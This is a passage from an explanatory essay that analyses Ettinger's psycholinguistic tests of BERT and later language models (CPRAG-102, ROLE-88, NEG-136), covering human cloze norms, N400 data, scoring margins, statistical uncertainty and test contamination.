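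This is partly a weakness of the contexts. A person who saw the word *touchdown* in a jumbled sentence, followed by "game of ____", would probably write *football* too. The high human cloze probability for such an item doesn't show that people needed pragmatic inference to answer. Human norms for the shuffled and shortened versions would show which contexts depend on inference, but Ettinger reports results on those versions only for BERT.

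### Saws, shovels and zebras

BERT's wrong answers are more informative than its scores. In one item, Pablo wants to cut lumber he has bought for shelves, so he asks to borrow something of his neighbour's, and the obvious answer is a saw. BERT-large's five most probable words were *car*, *house*, *room*, *truck* and *apartment*, most of which people do borrow but none of which cuts wood.

In another item, snow has piled up on the drive and the family can't get the car out. When Albert wakes up, his father hands him something, which a reader infers is a shovel. BERT-large predicted *note*, *letter*, *gun*, *blanket* and *newspaper*, any of which a father could hand over in a different story.

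In the zebra item, the narrator's sister is at a zoo and asks if someone painted the black and white stripes on an animal. The narrator explains that they are natural features of a ____. BERT-large predicted *cat*, *person*, *human*, *bird* and *species*. Here the model did use some information from the first sentence, since most of its predictions are kinds of animal, but it did not use the stripes.

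Ettinger reads all three sets of answers as fitting the second sentence, with no sign that BERT had inferred the situation in the first. The errors may have different causes. In the lumber item, BERT seems to have missed the pragmatic step of connecting the request to the shelves. If it had made that connection but lacked information about which tool to use, a knife or an axe would have been a more natural mistake. In the zebra item, the second sentence refers directly to the stripes, so the error looks more like a failure to retrieve a fact about zebras.

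CPRAG-102 can't show whether BERT lacks the knowledge or fails to make the inference, because every item requires both. A researcher could test the knowledge separately by also giving BERT a plain sentence such as "People cut lumber with a ____". If BERT answered *saw* there but *car* in the original item, it would have the knowledge but fail to make the inference.

### How much 34 contexts can show

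BERT always gives the same answers for the same contexts, so repeating the test would add no information. The uncertainty comes from the choice of contexts. If Federmeier and Kutas had written another 34 contexts of the same kind, BERT-large would probably not have got exactly 27 right again.

A confidence interval gives a range of success rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed score. The Wilson interval suits small samples. With $\hat{p}$ as the observed proportion, $n$ as the number of contexts and $z = 1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence, it is

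$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 27 out of 34, $\hat{p}$ is .794 and the interval runs from .63 to .90. BERT-large clearly did better than guessing, which would give .33. But we can't tell from the data whether it would prefer the right word in two-thirds of such contexts or in nearly nine-tenths. The interval also depends on treating the contexts as a random sample of similar ones, although the experimenters wrote them by hand and Ettinger removed some to suit BERT's vocabulary.

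The same arithmetic limits comparisons between models. Two models that take the same test can be compared with McNemar's test, which uses only the contexts that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If all of those contexts favour the same model, five give a p-value of .06 and six give .03. One model must therefore beat the other by at least six contexts, or 18 percentage points, for the difference to be significant at the usual .05 level.

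BERT-large and BERT-base differ by less than that. Ettinger writes that the larger model "soundly outperforms" the smaller on first choices, but it got 12 contexts right and the smaller got 8. Even if the larger model got right every context that the smaller one did, the p-value for the four extra would be .125. Ettinger does warn that the test sets are small and that conclusions from them should be conservative.

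More contexts would help, but they would also need human data. *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story* (2023) enlarged Ettinger's other two tests, on role reversal and negation, but left CPRAG-102 with its original 34 contexts and cloze norms. It used McNemar's test to check whether the larger sets could separate the best models. The new items had no cloze probabilities or N400 measurements, so the researchers had to define sensitivity differently.

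### Later models

In *Life after BERT*, Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022) ran the test on a wider range of models. They call the test CPRAG-126, but nearly all their percentages correspond to whole numbers of contexts out of 34. The table shows how often the expected word was among a model's top five predictions. RoBERTa and ALBERT are masked models that modify BERT's design or training, and T5 is a Google model trained to fill in missing stretches of text.

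| Model family | Scores from smallest to largest model (%) |
|---|---|
| BERT | 52.9, 52.9 |
| RoBERTa | 70.1, 82.4 |
| ALBERT, version 1 | 17.6, 35.3, 41.2, 82.4 |
| ALBERT, version 2 | 41.4, 47.1, 61.8, 85.3 |
| T5 | 20.6, 41.1, 50.0, 58.8 |

The best score, 85.3 per cent, is 29 of 34 contexts, compared with BERT's 18. Models released within about a year or two of BERT had therefore already closed most of the gap on this measure, although it only requires the expected word to be among a model's top five predictions, which is easier than ranking it first.

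Lialin and colleagues conclude that a model's parameter count doesn't predict its performance within a family. Their evidence comes mainly from oLMpics, a separate set of reasoning tasks. On CPRAG-102, scores rise with each increase in size in every family except BERT. Size predicts scores poorly across families, however. The largest ALBERT, with at most 235 million parameters, beat a T5 model with 2.8 billion. ALBERT reuses the same parameters in all its layers, so its parameter count is low for the amount of computation it does.

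Scores also depended heavily on punctuation. Ettinger had put a full stop after the gap to encourage BERT to predict a single word rather than the start of a phrase. When Lialin and colleagues left it out, BERT's accuracy fell from 52.9 per cent to 3 per cent (from 18 contexts to 1), and RoBERTa's fell from 70.1 to 47.1 per cent. Removing the full stop can't have changed what BERT knows about football and lipstick, so a low score on this test may reflect the format of the question. The full stop also complicates comparisons between types of model, because a left-to-right model can't use a hint that comes after the gap.

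Some answers that count as errors are good English. In one item, Rosaline announces "Checkmate" with glee, and the next sentence says she was getting really good at ____. The expected word is *chess*, but many models predicted *this*, *that* or *it*. Lialin and colleagues judged 79.4 per cent of the largest T5 model's predictions plausible, while its official score was 58.8 per cent.

Pronouns and other very common words explain only a little of that difference. When the team removed 179 such words from T5's possible answers, the largest model's score rose from 55.9 to 58.8 per cent, a gain of one context. Even that gain is uncertain, because the paper's main table already lists 58.8 per cent for the model with no words removed. Most of the plausible errors must therefore be other words that fit the sentence but weren't people's most common choice.

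Other items depend on knowledge that many people lack. In one, a child shouts that he is an animal like Eeyore, and his mother wonders why he is pretending to be a ____. The answer, *donkey*, is easy for anyone who knows the English names in *Winnie-the-Pooh*, but only one of the four researchers could complete the item. A model that fails it may lack a fact about a children's book, and a norming study with different participants might have produced a much lower cloze probability.

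### An implausible set of scores

Lialin and colleagues also repeated Ettinger's comparison between the expected word and the two wrong ones, but the results are hard to believe. The largest RoBERTa model ranked the expected word above both wrong ones in only 29.4 per cent of contexts, or 10 out of 34, yet it had the expected word in its top five in 28. Both figures can be right only if, in at least 18 contexts, the expected word was in the top five and one of the two wrong words ranked even higher. In the lipstick item, that would mean *mascara* or *bracelet* ranked above *lipstick* in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. This could happen occasionally, but not in more than half of the contexts.

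The other models' results make a scoring error look more likely. BERT and DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, scored between 70.6 and 79.4 per cent. A model that had learned nothing about the contexts should score near 33 per cent by guessing, but all 19 of the remaining models, including five from the GPT family, scored below that. The smallest T5 model scored 5.9 per cent.

Lialin and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. One possible cause is how the models split text into tokens. BERT and DistilBERT share a tokeniser that stores a word such as *lipstick* without any extra mark. The other models' tokenisers mark where a new word begins, so the token for *lipstick* after a space differs from the token for the same letters inside a longer word. A program that looked up the unmarked version would retrieve the probability of the wrong token. The scores for the first five choices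 wouldn't be affected if the program turned the model's predictions back into text before comparing them with the answer. Until someone reruns the comparison, these preference scores shouldn't count as evidence that RoBERTa or GPT-2 was less sensitive than BERT.

### Newer models and published answers

A limited search found no published CPRAG-102 scores for models from 2025 or 2026. Current models are far more capable than those in the table and would very likely produce "saw" for the lumber item and "shovel" for the snow item. But a high score would be hard to interpret because the answers have been public for years.

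Ettinger put the test sets and code on GitHub in 2019. The release includes notes on the knowledge and reasoning that each CPRAG-102 item requires. Ettinger's paper also prints several of the contexts and explains the knowledge and inference behind some of the answers, and Lialin and colleagues print other contexts. If a model is trained on web text collected since then, its training data could include the contexts, the answers and an explanation of how to get from one to the other. This overlap between test items and training data is called contamination.

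The test's public release could not have affected the original BERT results, because Google released BERT before Ettinger published the test. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, which are also unlikely to contain the materials of a brain-response experiment. Newer models could have seen the published items, but that doesn't show that any given model has memorised them. A model can easily fail to memorise a small file in an enormous training set, and developers sometimes remove known test data.

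Contamination could affect the measures differently. If a model had memorised the text of the lumber item, it might assign *saw* a probability close to 1, well above the share of people who wrote it. It would choose the correct word first and prefer it very strongly to the wrong ones, so it would look more sensitive than people are. Exposure to a discussion of the item could have a weaker effect, making *saw* more likely without the model memorising the exact wording. In either case, we would not learn how the model handles a new situation that calls for the same kind of inference.

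Ettinger's altered contexts offer a partial check for memorisation. A model that still answered every item correctly after the first sentence had been shuffled and the second cut to two words would arouse suspicion. But a capable model can often reconstruct a scrambled sentence, so a high score wouldn't prove memorisation. A better check is to change a detail so that the correct answer changes. If Pablo wanted to slice bread instead of cutting lumber, a model that followed the situation would answer *knife*, while one that relied on memory of the published item might still answer *saw*.

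The most direct solution is to write new contexts to the same design and keep them private. They would need new cloze norms, and it would make sense to write many more than 34, because a model with a perfect score on the existing set could still have a success rate of only about 90 per cent on similar contexts. The existing set also cannot distinguish between two models that both score 34 out of 34.

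## What an average gap in human cloze probability shows

Ettinger uses human cloze probabilities as a baseline for judging how well BERT separates good completions from bad ones. In the data behind CPRAG-102, the expected word's cloze probability averages about .74 higher than that of the wrong words. Ettinger takes this to reflect "a very strong human sensitivity" to the quality of a completion. People clearly are sensitive to it, but the size of the gap also depends on other things, above all which contexts the experimenters chose.

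The cloze gap for one context is the cloze probability of the expected word minus that of a wrong word. With $e_i$ as the expected word in context $c_i$, $b_i$ as a wrong word and $N$ as the number of contexts, the mean gap is

$$\bar{G} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,p_{\text{cloze}}(e_i \mid c_i) - p_{\text{cloze}}(b_i \mid c_i)\,\right] = \bar{p}_e - \bar{p}_b$$

The average gap equals the difference between the average probabilities, so the published averages are enough to calculate it. For wrong words from the same category as the expected word, the gap is .74 − .004 = .736. For wrong words from a different category, it is .74 − .001 = .739. Both round to .74.

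On these averages, 1,000 answers would include about 740 expected words, four same-category wrong words and one different-category wrong word. The gap doesn't include the other 255. Some of those would probably be good answers, since someone might well ask the woman in the lipstick item to stop wearing *make-up*.

These figures are fairly strong evidence that most people, given time, use both sentences to converge on a word that fits, and that almost nobody produces either of the wrong ones. It is harder to tell from the gap how sensitive people are, or how a model's gap should compare with theirs.

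### How the choice of contexts affects the gap

The gap can't exceed the cloze probability of the expected word, because a cloze probability can't be negative. In the CPRAG-102 source data, people gave the wrong words so rarely that the gap is more than 99 per cent of that maximum. The mean gap is therefore almost equal to the mean constraint of the contexts.

The sentence about James and his doctor, in which *rash* has a cloze probability of .09, has low constraint. If a researcher used *bracelet* as the wrong word, the gap could be at most .09, about an eighth of the CPRAG-102 average. But readers could surely tell *rash* from *bracelet* as easily as they can tell *lipstick* from *bracelet*.

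Experimenters often choose contexts that strongly constrain the missing word. Quante, Bölte and Zwitserlood (2018), in *Dissociating predictability, plausibility and possibility of sentence continuations in reading*, used 150 German contexts and required at least half of the people in the norming study to agree on the missing noun. The expected nouns had an average cloze probability of .77. The average was .89 in the English experiment by DeLong and colleagues that they were replicating. The German team translated some of its contexts and wrote others itself, so the difference in averages doesn't show that English speakers are more sensitive to context than German speakers.

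Contexts taken from ordinary text would produce a much smaller gap. *Limits on lexical prediction during reading* reports that only 5 per cent of content words (such as nouns and verbs) in its passages were highly predictable. A test that needs clear right answers can reasonably use unusually predictable contexts, but the resulting gap describes how people complete those contexts and doesn't measure human sensitivity in general.

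The .74 average also covers contexts that BERT never completed, including those Ettinger dropped because the expected word was missing from BERT's vocabulary, which tends to exclude rarer words. People might agree less often on rare words, or they might agree more often if contexts have to be more specific to make a rare word the obvious answer. The human gap for the 34 contexts could therefore be higher or lower than .74.

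An average can also hide large differences between contexts. A mean of .74 across 34 contexts could come from an expected word with a cloze probability of .74 in every context, or from .90 in 27 contexts and .12 in the other seven. In those seven, a model that missed the expected word would be failing where most people fail too. The item about Eeyore, which only one of four researchers could complete, might be such a context. Even in the German study, which excluded everything below .50, the cloze probabilities of the expected nouns had a standard deviation of .14.

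Ettinger also compares two different statistics, the average size of the gap for humans and the percentage of contexts in which the gap exceeds .01 for BERT. The matching human percentage would probably be close to 100, because in a norming study with 100 respondents, a context would pass if just two more people wrote *lipstick* than *mascara*.

### The group's share and one person's confidence

A cloze probability of .74, like the .927 for *hands* in the gardening sentence, doesn't necessarily measure any one person's confidence. Jacobs and colleagues point out that treating cloze data as a single probability distribution assumes that all respondents share the same random process.

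Suppose each person $j$ has some probability $q_j$ of writing *lipstick* on a given occasion. The cloze probability estimates the average of these values, $\bar{q}$. Many different groups can have the same average, and the table shows three invented examples. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen person would write *lipstick* on two separate occasions, if the first answer had no effect on the second.

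| Group | Each person's probability of writing *lipstick* | Cloze probability | Chance of writing it twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alike | .74 for everyone | .74 | .55 |
| Moderate differences | .90 for 80% of people, .10 for 20% | .74 | .65 |
| Fixed answers | 1 for 74% of people, 0 for 26% | .74 | .74 |

If the same people were tested again after a break long enough for them to forget their first answers, the chance of a person writing the word both times would be $\bar{q}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(q)$, where the variance measures how much people differ. Retesting could therefore separate the three groups. A standard norming study can't, because it collects only one answer per person.

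There is good evidence that people differ in their expectations. *Predictive language processing revealing usage-based variation* (Verhagen, Mos and colleagues, 2018) compared Dutch recruiters, job-seekers and people who were not looking for work. Participants completed 35 phrases typical of job advertisements, such as the Dutch for "good communication ____", and 35 typical of news reports. Experience with job advertisements affected how people expected the job-advertisement phrases to end.

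The same participants then saw each phrase with a particular final word and read that word aloud as quickly as they could. Their own earlier completions helped predict how soon they started speaking, even after Verhagen and colleagues controlled for predictability measures based on pooled data. Individual expectations therefore contain information that a group average loses. The completion task differed from a standard cloze task because participants listed every completion that came to mind. People also probably differ less in what they know about lipstick than in what they know about recruitment.

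Even if everyone were alike, .74 need not measure how strongly they expected the word. Staub, Grant and colleagues (2015), in *The influence of cloze probability and item constraint on cloze task response time*, explain a cloze response as a race between candidate words, in which each word gains activation and the first to finish becomes the answer. How often a word wins depends on its average lead and on how much the finishing times vary between occasions.

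Suppose *lipstick* had only one competitor and the difference between their finishing times followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. With an average lead of 64 milliseconds, *lipstick* would finish first 74 per cent of the time, so its cloze probability would be 0.74. If the standard deviation were only 20 milliseconds, the same average lead would give it a cloze probability above 0.99.

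A model that gives *lipstick* a probability of .30 is therefore not necessarily less confident than a typical person.

### Words that nobody writes

A cloze probability near zero means that hardly anyone produced the word, not that people judged it impossible. Quante and colleagues tested this difference directly. In one of their contexts, Alice breaks her leg, and a doctor x-rays it and puts it in a *cast*, a *wheelchair* or a *bird*, depending on the version. *Wheelchair* and *bird* both belong to groups of words with an average cloze probability below .01, but a reader can make sense only of *wheelchair*.

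Thirty-six volunteers gave the cloze responses. Eight raters scored each finished text from 1 to 5 for how plausible it was and from 1 to 4 for how possible its meaning was in real life.

| Type of noun | Example | Mean cloze probability | Plausibility (1–5) | Possibility (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | *cast*, for a broken leg | .77 | 4.68 | 3.77 |
| Unexpected but somewhat plausible | *wheelchair*, for a broken leg | below .01 | 2.96 | 3.19 |
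| Implausible but possible | *pig*, bought to save space in a small room | below .01 | 1.11 | 2.00 |
| Implausible and impossible | *bird*, for a broken leg | below .01 | 1.02 | 1.20 |

With 36 volunteers, a single answer gives a word a cloze probability of about .03, so an average below .01 means that most of the unexpected words were never given as answers. All three kinds of unexpected word had cloze probabilities near zero, but raters clearly distinguished them. Brain responses from 32 other people also differed between the plausible and implausible unexpected nouns.

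Words with a near-zero cloze probability can get very different plausibility ratings. The cloze gap between *cast* and *wheelchair* is about the same as the gap between *cast* and *bird*, although *bird* is a far worse ending, so a gap of this kind can't measure how bad the bad completion is. The team chose words on both sides of a plausibility rating of 1.5, so the results don't show how many unproduced words are plausible in general.

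The same applies to the wrong words in CPRAG-102. After a man scores a touchdown, it would be odd to say that he enjoyed nothing more than a good game of baseball, but it could be true. A model that gave *baseball* a probability of .05 would depart from what people write, but it would not necessarily be predicting something impossible. Plausibility ratings would help separate odd predictions from absurd ones.

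### Margin, ratio, rank and renormalised share

A model's raw gap is on a different scale from the human gap because the model divides its probability among its whole vocabulary. If several other endings are acceptable, they can receive much of that probability without making the model worse at distinguishing *lipstick* from *mascara*.

Jacobs and Grobol found that the language model Pythia-2.8B gave a probability of only about .25 to words with a human cloze probability of about .75. The model's raw gap between such a word and a wrong one therefore can't exceed about .25, even if the wrong word gets zero. The model's low probabilities are only partly due to its giving some probability to words that no one answered with. When the researchers recalculated its probabilities over only the answers people gave, the model still mostly gave the .75 words too little.

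Ettinger's .01 margin is one way to compare the expected word with the wrong ones. Another is the ratio of the expected word's probability to that of the more probable wrong word. A third is the expected word's rank by probability, either among the three candidates or in the whole vocabulary.

Renormalising divides the expected word's probability by the total for all the candidates:

$$P(e \mid \{e, b_1, b_2\}) = \frac{p(e)}{p(e) + p(b_1) + p(b_2)}$$

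This is Luce's choice rule, in which the probability of choosing an option is its weight divided by the total weight of the available options. Jacobs and Grobol's adjustment also uses this rule, but here the options are the three candidates in a CPRAG-102 item.

The table compares two invented models on a single item, with the human averages for the source materials alongside.

| | Model A | Model B | Human averages |
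|---|---|---|---|
| Expected word | .020 | .008 | .74 |
| Same-category wrong word | .005 | .0001 | .004 |
| Different-category wrong word | .001 | .0001 | .001 |
| Gap to the more probable wrong word | .015 | .0079 | .736 |
| Passes the .01 margin | yes | no | yes |
| Ratio | 4 | 80 | 185 |
| Rank among the three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Renormalised share | .77 | .98 | .99 |

Model A passes the margin although it gives the expected word only four times the probability of a wrong one, while Model B fails with a ratio of 80. The difference in surprisal between the two words is 2 bits for Model A and about 6.3 bits for Model B. If sensitivity means telling a good word from a bad one, Model B is much more sensitive, and the margin ranks the models in the wrong order.

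As a more extreme case, suppose a model gave each candidate one-hundredth of its human cloze probability, so that the expected word got .0074 and the wrong words got .00004 and .00001. The ratios between candidates would match the human ones, with the expected word 185 times as probable as the likelier wrong word, but the model would fail because its largest possible gap is below .01. That margin is small compared with the expected word's human cloze probability of .74, but it is about 300 times the average token's probability in BERT, which would be about .00003 if BERT spread its probability evenly over its vocabulary.

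Ratios have their own weakness, because they don't show how likely the model is to produce the word. If *saw* had a probability of .00002 in the lumber item and a wrong word had .0000002, the ratio would be 100, even if the model gave nearly all its probability to *car* and *house*.

Human ratios are also unreliable for single contexts. If 74 people out of 100 write *lipstick* and one writes *mascara*, the ratio is 74. If one more person writes *mascara* instead of some other word, the ratio drops to 37, and if nobody writes it, the ratio is undefined. This follows from the low resolution that Nair and Oh identify as a weakness of cloze data. The 185 in the table is a ratio of two averages, so it may differ from the typical ratio for an item.

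The renormalised share handles zeros better and always lies between 0 and 1, but it depends on which candidates the researcher includes. Model B's .98 comes from comparing the expected word with two very improbable ones. If the researcher added a good alternative such as *makeup*, and Model B gave it a probability of .012, the expected word's share would fall to .40 with no change in the model.

Rank is useful because it doesn't depend on the scale of the probabilities. A word's raw probability alone may not determine its rank. Model A's expected word could rank anywhere from first to 49th in the vocabulary, and Model B's anywhere from first to 124th, depending on how the remaining probability is divided. But rank doesn't measure the size of a preference, since a word with a probability of .40 outranks one with .39 just as .90 outranks .01.

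### A defence of the .01 margin

Ettinger was aware of the difference in scale and compared the two kinds of probability only loosely. The margin is also much easier to meet than a requirement to match people, because a model needs a gap just over 1/74 the size of the average human gap.

Raw probabilities are also worth looking at because a cloze task measures what people produce, and a model's raw probability for a word determines how often it would produce that word if it sampled its answers. In 100 attempts, people would give the expected word about 74 times, Model A about twice, and Model B, despite its ratio of 80, about once.

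The contexts are highly constraining, and the full stop after the blank narrows the options further, so a model that uses all the information should give the expected word a large share of the probability. A very small raw gap is therefore good evidence that a model predicts these endings poorly, though it may still be able to distinguish a good ending from a bad one.

A more direct comparison of production needs no margin. The .74 is also the average chance that one respondent's single answer is the expected word. If that average holds for the 34 contexts, a typical participant would give the expected word in about 25 of them. BERT-large, which also gives one first choice per context, produced it in 12. This comparison gives good support to Ettinger's conclusion that BERT fell short of people.

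The comparison slightly favors BERT, because a model's first choice is always its most probable word, while one person's answer may be unusual. A model whose probabilities exactly matched the group's would get all 34 contexts right, because the expected word is the group's most common answer.

BERT-large's other score, 79.4 per cent, is the share of contexts in which it preferred the expected word to both wrong ones. This score is not comparable with the human cloze figure of .74, so it does not show that BERT beat people. In a cloze task, someone who writes *make-up* lowers the score for *lipstick* without having chosen a wrong word. A comparable human score would come from asking people to choose between *lipstick*, *mascara* and *bracelet*, and they would probably be right nearly every time.

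### What a fairer report would contain

A fairer report would give the human cloze probabilities and the number of respondents for each context the model completed. Readers could then see whether the model's errors fall on contexts where people also disagree. Plausibility ratings for the wrong words would show how serious each error is.

The report should include the model's probabilities for all three candidates and the expected word's rank in the full vocabulary. If it uses a margin, it should give results for several margins, such as .001, .01 and .1, because any single cut-off is arbitrary. Any human figure beside these results should use the same statistic, whether that is a mean gap or a percentage.

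BERT-large fails seven contexts only when the right word must win by a margin of .01. In these contexts, the model may have given the right word only a slightly higher probability than the others, or, like Model B, a much higher probability relative to the others when all were low. The published percentages are the same in both cases, but the 102 individual probabilities, three for each context, would distinguish them.

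## Role reversal and negation: tests with a smaller human gap or no cloze baseline

Ettinger published CPRAG-102 together with two other tests. ROLE-88 tests whether a model is sensitive to who did what to whom. The average human cloze gap on its source materials is .233, less than a third of the CPRAG-102 figure. NEG-136 tests whether a model is sensitive to the word *not*, and it has no human cloze gap. People can understand both kinds of sentence, so these differences mostly come from the material.

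### Customers and waitresses

ROLE-88 consists of pairs of contexts such as "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had ____" and "The restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer had ____". *Served* is a good ending for the first context, where the waitress is acting, but an odd one for the second, where the customer is. Both contexts contain the same words, so a reader who noticed only that the sentence involved a waitress and a customer would expect *served* in either.

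Chow, Smith, Lau and Phillips wrote the sentences for a brain-response experiment published in 2016. *Served* produced an N400 of about the same size in both contexts. But the N400 changed when they replaced one of the people in the sentence. For example, *evicted* produced a smaller N400 after "which tenant the landlord had" than after "which realtor the landlord had". They concluded that the brain's first predictions about a verb use the meanings of the nouns in its clause but not their roles.

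Cloze responses do reflect the roles. With $v_i$ as the verb, $c_i^{+}$ as the context it fits and $c_i^{-}$ as the reversed context, the average gap is

$$\bar{G}_{\text{role}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,p_{\text{cloze}}(v_i \mid c_i^{+}) - p_{\text{cloze}}(v_i \mid c_i^{-})\,\right]$$

Unlike the gap in CPRAG-102, which is between two words in one context, the role-reversal gap is between the same verb's probabilities in two contexts. A general preference for common verbs therefore doesn't help a model. But a verb's probability can also drop in the reversed context because another verb fits especially well there.

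### Why the human gap is only .233

Kim, Oines and Sikos (2015), in *Prediction during sentence comprehension is more than a sum of lexical associations*, point out that the verbs Chow's team treated as highly predictable made up only about 25 to 28 per cent of cloze responses, even in contexts they fitted. Psycholinguists would normally call such contexts low-constraint. Other verbs fitted too, since a waitress could also have seated, ignored or overcharged the customer.

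If the averages describe the same sentences, 25 to 28 out of 100 people would write the verb in the fitting context and about two to five would write it in the reversed one. The gap cannot exceed the verb's cloze probability in the fitting context, so .233 is between 83 and 93 per cent of the largest possible gap. The gap is therefore smaller than in CPRAG-102 mostly because these contexts constrain the next word less.

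Other measures also show that people understand the roles. Nakamura, Momma and colleagues (2024) report in *Task and Timing Effects in Argument Role Sensitivity* that participants in most of these experiments reliably judge the reversed sentences implausible, even though their N400 doesn't distinguish them from the plausible ones. The team ran its own tests with two-word Japanese sentences in which a case marker shows, for instance, whether a bee is the one that stings. People's cloze responses fit the roles even under time pressure, but the N400 was sensitive to the roles only when the verb appeared after a longer delay. Nakamura and colleagues propose that unsuitable verbs become active at first and that a checking process then suppresses them, which happens faster when people have to produce an answer.

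Some reversed sentences are also unusual but possible. Kim and colleagues note that a meal can't devour anything, but a customer can serve a waitress. A person who writes *served* in the reversed context may therefore have understood the sentence correctly.

### How BERT did on ROLE-88

Ettinger started with 60 pairs and kept the 44 whose best completions were single tokens for BERT. BERT-base gave the verb a higher probability in the fitting context for 75.0 per cent of these pairs (33 of 44), and BERT-large for 86.4 per cent (38). When the difference in probability had to exceed .01, the scores dropped to 31.8 per cent (14) and 43.2 per cent (19).

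The .01 margin eliminated half of BERT-large's successes on ROLE-88, compared with about a quarter on CPRAG-102. But the margin is about 1/23 of the human gap on ROLE-88 and 1/74 on CPRAG-102. A model that gave every word one-fiftieth of its human cloze probability would have an average gap of about .005 on ROLE-88, below the margin, and .015 on CPRAG-102, above it. The steeper drop on ROLE-88 is therefore weak evidence that role reversal is harder for BERT than commonsense inference.

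A large gap can be misleading too. BERT-large gave *served* a probability .6 higher when the waitress was the agent than when the customer was, and BERT-base gave it one .37 higher. Both gaps exceed the human average, but both models still ranked *served* first when the customer was the agent.

Ettinger also grouped the contexts by the cloze probability of people's most popular answer and measured how often BERT predicted that answer. The table gives the percentages and the group sizes calculated from them.

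| Cloze probability of the top answer | Contexts | BERT-base, first choice | BERT-large, first choice | BERT-base, first five | BERT-large, first five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to .17 | 25 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 24.0 | 28.0 |
| Above .17, up to .23 | 23 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 26.1 | 34.8 |
| Above .23, up to .33 | 23 | 17.4 | 17.4 | 21.7 | 39.1 |
| Above .33, up to .77 | 17 | 11.8 | 29.4 | 41.1 | 52.9 |

BERT-large's top five predictions included the popular answer more often when people agreed more. However, the last group has only 17 contexts. The top five included the popular answer in nine of them (52.9 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 31 to 74 per cent).

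In 71 of the 88 contexts, no more than a third of people gave the most popular answer. The limits of the four groups imply that a typical participant would give it in roughly 15 to 30 contexts. BERT-base's first choice matched it in 13 and BERT-large's in 12. One person's answers would score only about 17 to 34 per cent, so BERT-large's accuracy of 14 per cent is less poor than it looks by itself.

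Ettinger replaced the nouns with the generic words *one* and *other* to find out which words BERT was using. Replacing the object noun (*customer* in "which customer the waitress had") lowered BERT-large's top-five accuracy from 37.5 to 18.2 per cent but barely changed BERT-base's, which went from 27.3 to 26.1 per cent. BERT-large seems to have combined information about both participants, while BERT-base often relied on only one.

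### Role reversal in other models

Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, used the N400 as the human baseline instead. They tested versions of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa on 120 of the role swaps and 120 of the noun replacements from Chow's materials. They subtracted each verb's surprisal in the plausible context from its surprisal in the implausible one. This measures the ratio between the two probabilities, so it doesn't penalise a model for spreading its predictions over many verbs.

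Much like the N400, the models were less sensitive to swapped roles than to replaced nouns. The smallest GPT-2 showed no sensitivity to the swaps, so it resembled the N400 most closely and would match cloze responses worst. Another set of 96 items contrasted sentences such as "The hearty meal was devoured" and "The hearty meal was devouring". The N400 doesn't distinguish these verb forms either, but every model strongly distinguished them.

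Lee and colleagues also examined attention heads, the components that control how much a model draws on each earlier word. In the smallest GPT-2, the head most focused on subjects gave the correct subject a weight of about .53 and the object about .18. The model apparently had information about who was acting but used little of it to predict the verb. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about four language models in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* Some attention heads captured the roles reliably, but the roles influenced the models' sentence representations less than they influence people's.

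### Robins and trees

NEG-136 is based partly on an experiment by Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983), in *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*. Their participants judged whether sentences such as "A sparrow is a vehicle" were true. False affirmative sentences produced a more negative brain response than true ones, similar to an N400. Among sentences containing *not*, the true ones produced the more negative response. "A sparrow is not a vehicle" is true, but *sparrow* and *vehicle* don't belong together, and the response reflected that mismatch rather than the truth of the sentence.

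Ettinger built 72 sentences of the same kind from the experiment's 18 nouns and nine categories. "A robin is a ____" has an obvious answer, *bird*, but "A robin is not a ____" could end in *tree*, *mammal*, *penguin*, *lorry* or thousands of other words. If three people out of 100 wrote *tree* and one carelessly wrote *bird*, the cloze gap would be .02, although all 100 know that a robin is a bird and not a tree.

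Ettinger therefore used truth as the standard. A model passes an item if it gives the true completion a higher probability than the false one. Both sizes of BERT passed every affirmative item and failed every negative one, preferring *bird* to *tree* after "A robin is not a". A model that ignored the word *not* would get the same scores. Averaging the two scores would give 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

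Truth is a workable standard, but unlike cloze probability, it doesn't measure what people would write. Few people would write that a robin is not a tree, so a model trained to predict text has little reason to give *tree* a high probability. It still shouldn't give *bird* a higher probability, because *bird* makes the sentence false.

### Negation that people would use

Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, suspected that the oddness of such sentences explained Fischler's results. People normally use negation to deny something a listener might believe, as in "A whale is not a fish", but nobody thinks that a robin is a tree.

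They had 30 students rate sentences from 1 to 5 for truth and for how natural they would be in conversation. True negative sentences like "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous" scored 4.52 for truth and 3.90 for naturalness. Those like "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous" scored 4.77 for truth but 1.93 for naturalness. They then recorded the brain responses of other students and analysed data from 24 of them. In the natural negative sentences, false words produced a larger N400 than true ones, as in affirmative sentences. In the unnatural ones, true and false words produced similar responses.

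Ettinger added 64 sentences from this study, for a total of 136. The table shows how often BERT gave the true completion a higher probability than the false one.

| Sentences | BERT-base, affirmative (%) | BERT-base, negative (%) | BERT-large, affirmative (%) | BERT-large, negative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple category statements | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| More natural | 62.5 | 87.5 | 75.0 | 100 |
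| Less natural | 75.0 | 0 | 75.0 | 0 |

Each percentage in the last two rows comes from only eight contexts. BERT-large was right on all eight natural negative sentences and on six of the affirmative ones, so adding *not* must have correctly reversed its preference in six contexts. The sample is too small for a firm conclusion, but it shows that BERT could respond to negation. This is probably because writers produce more sentences like the natural ones, giving the model more examples to learn from.

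### What larger test sets changed

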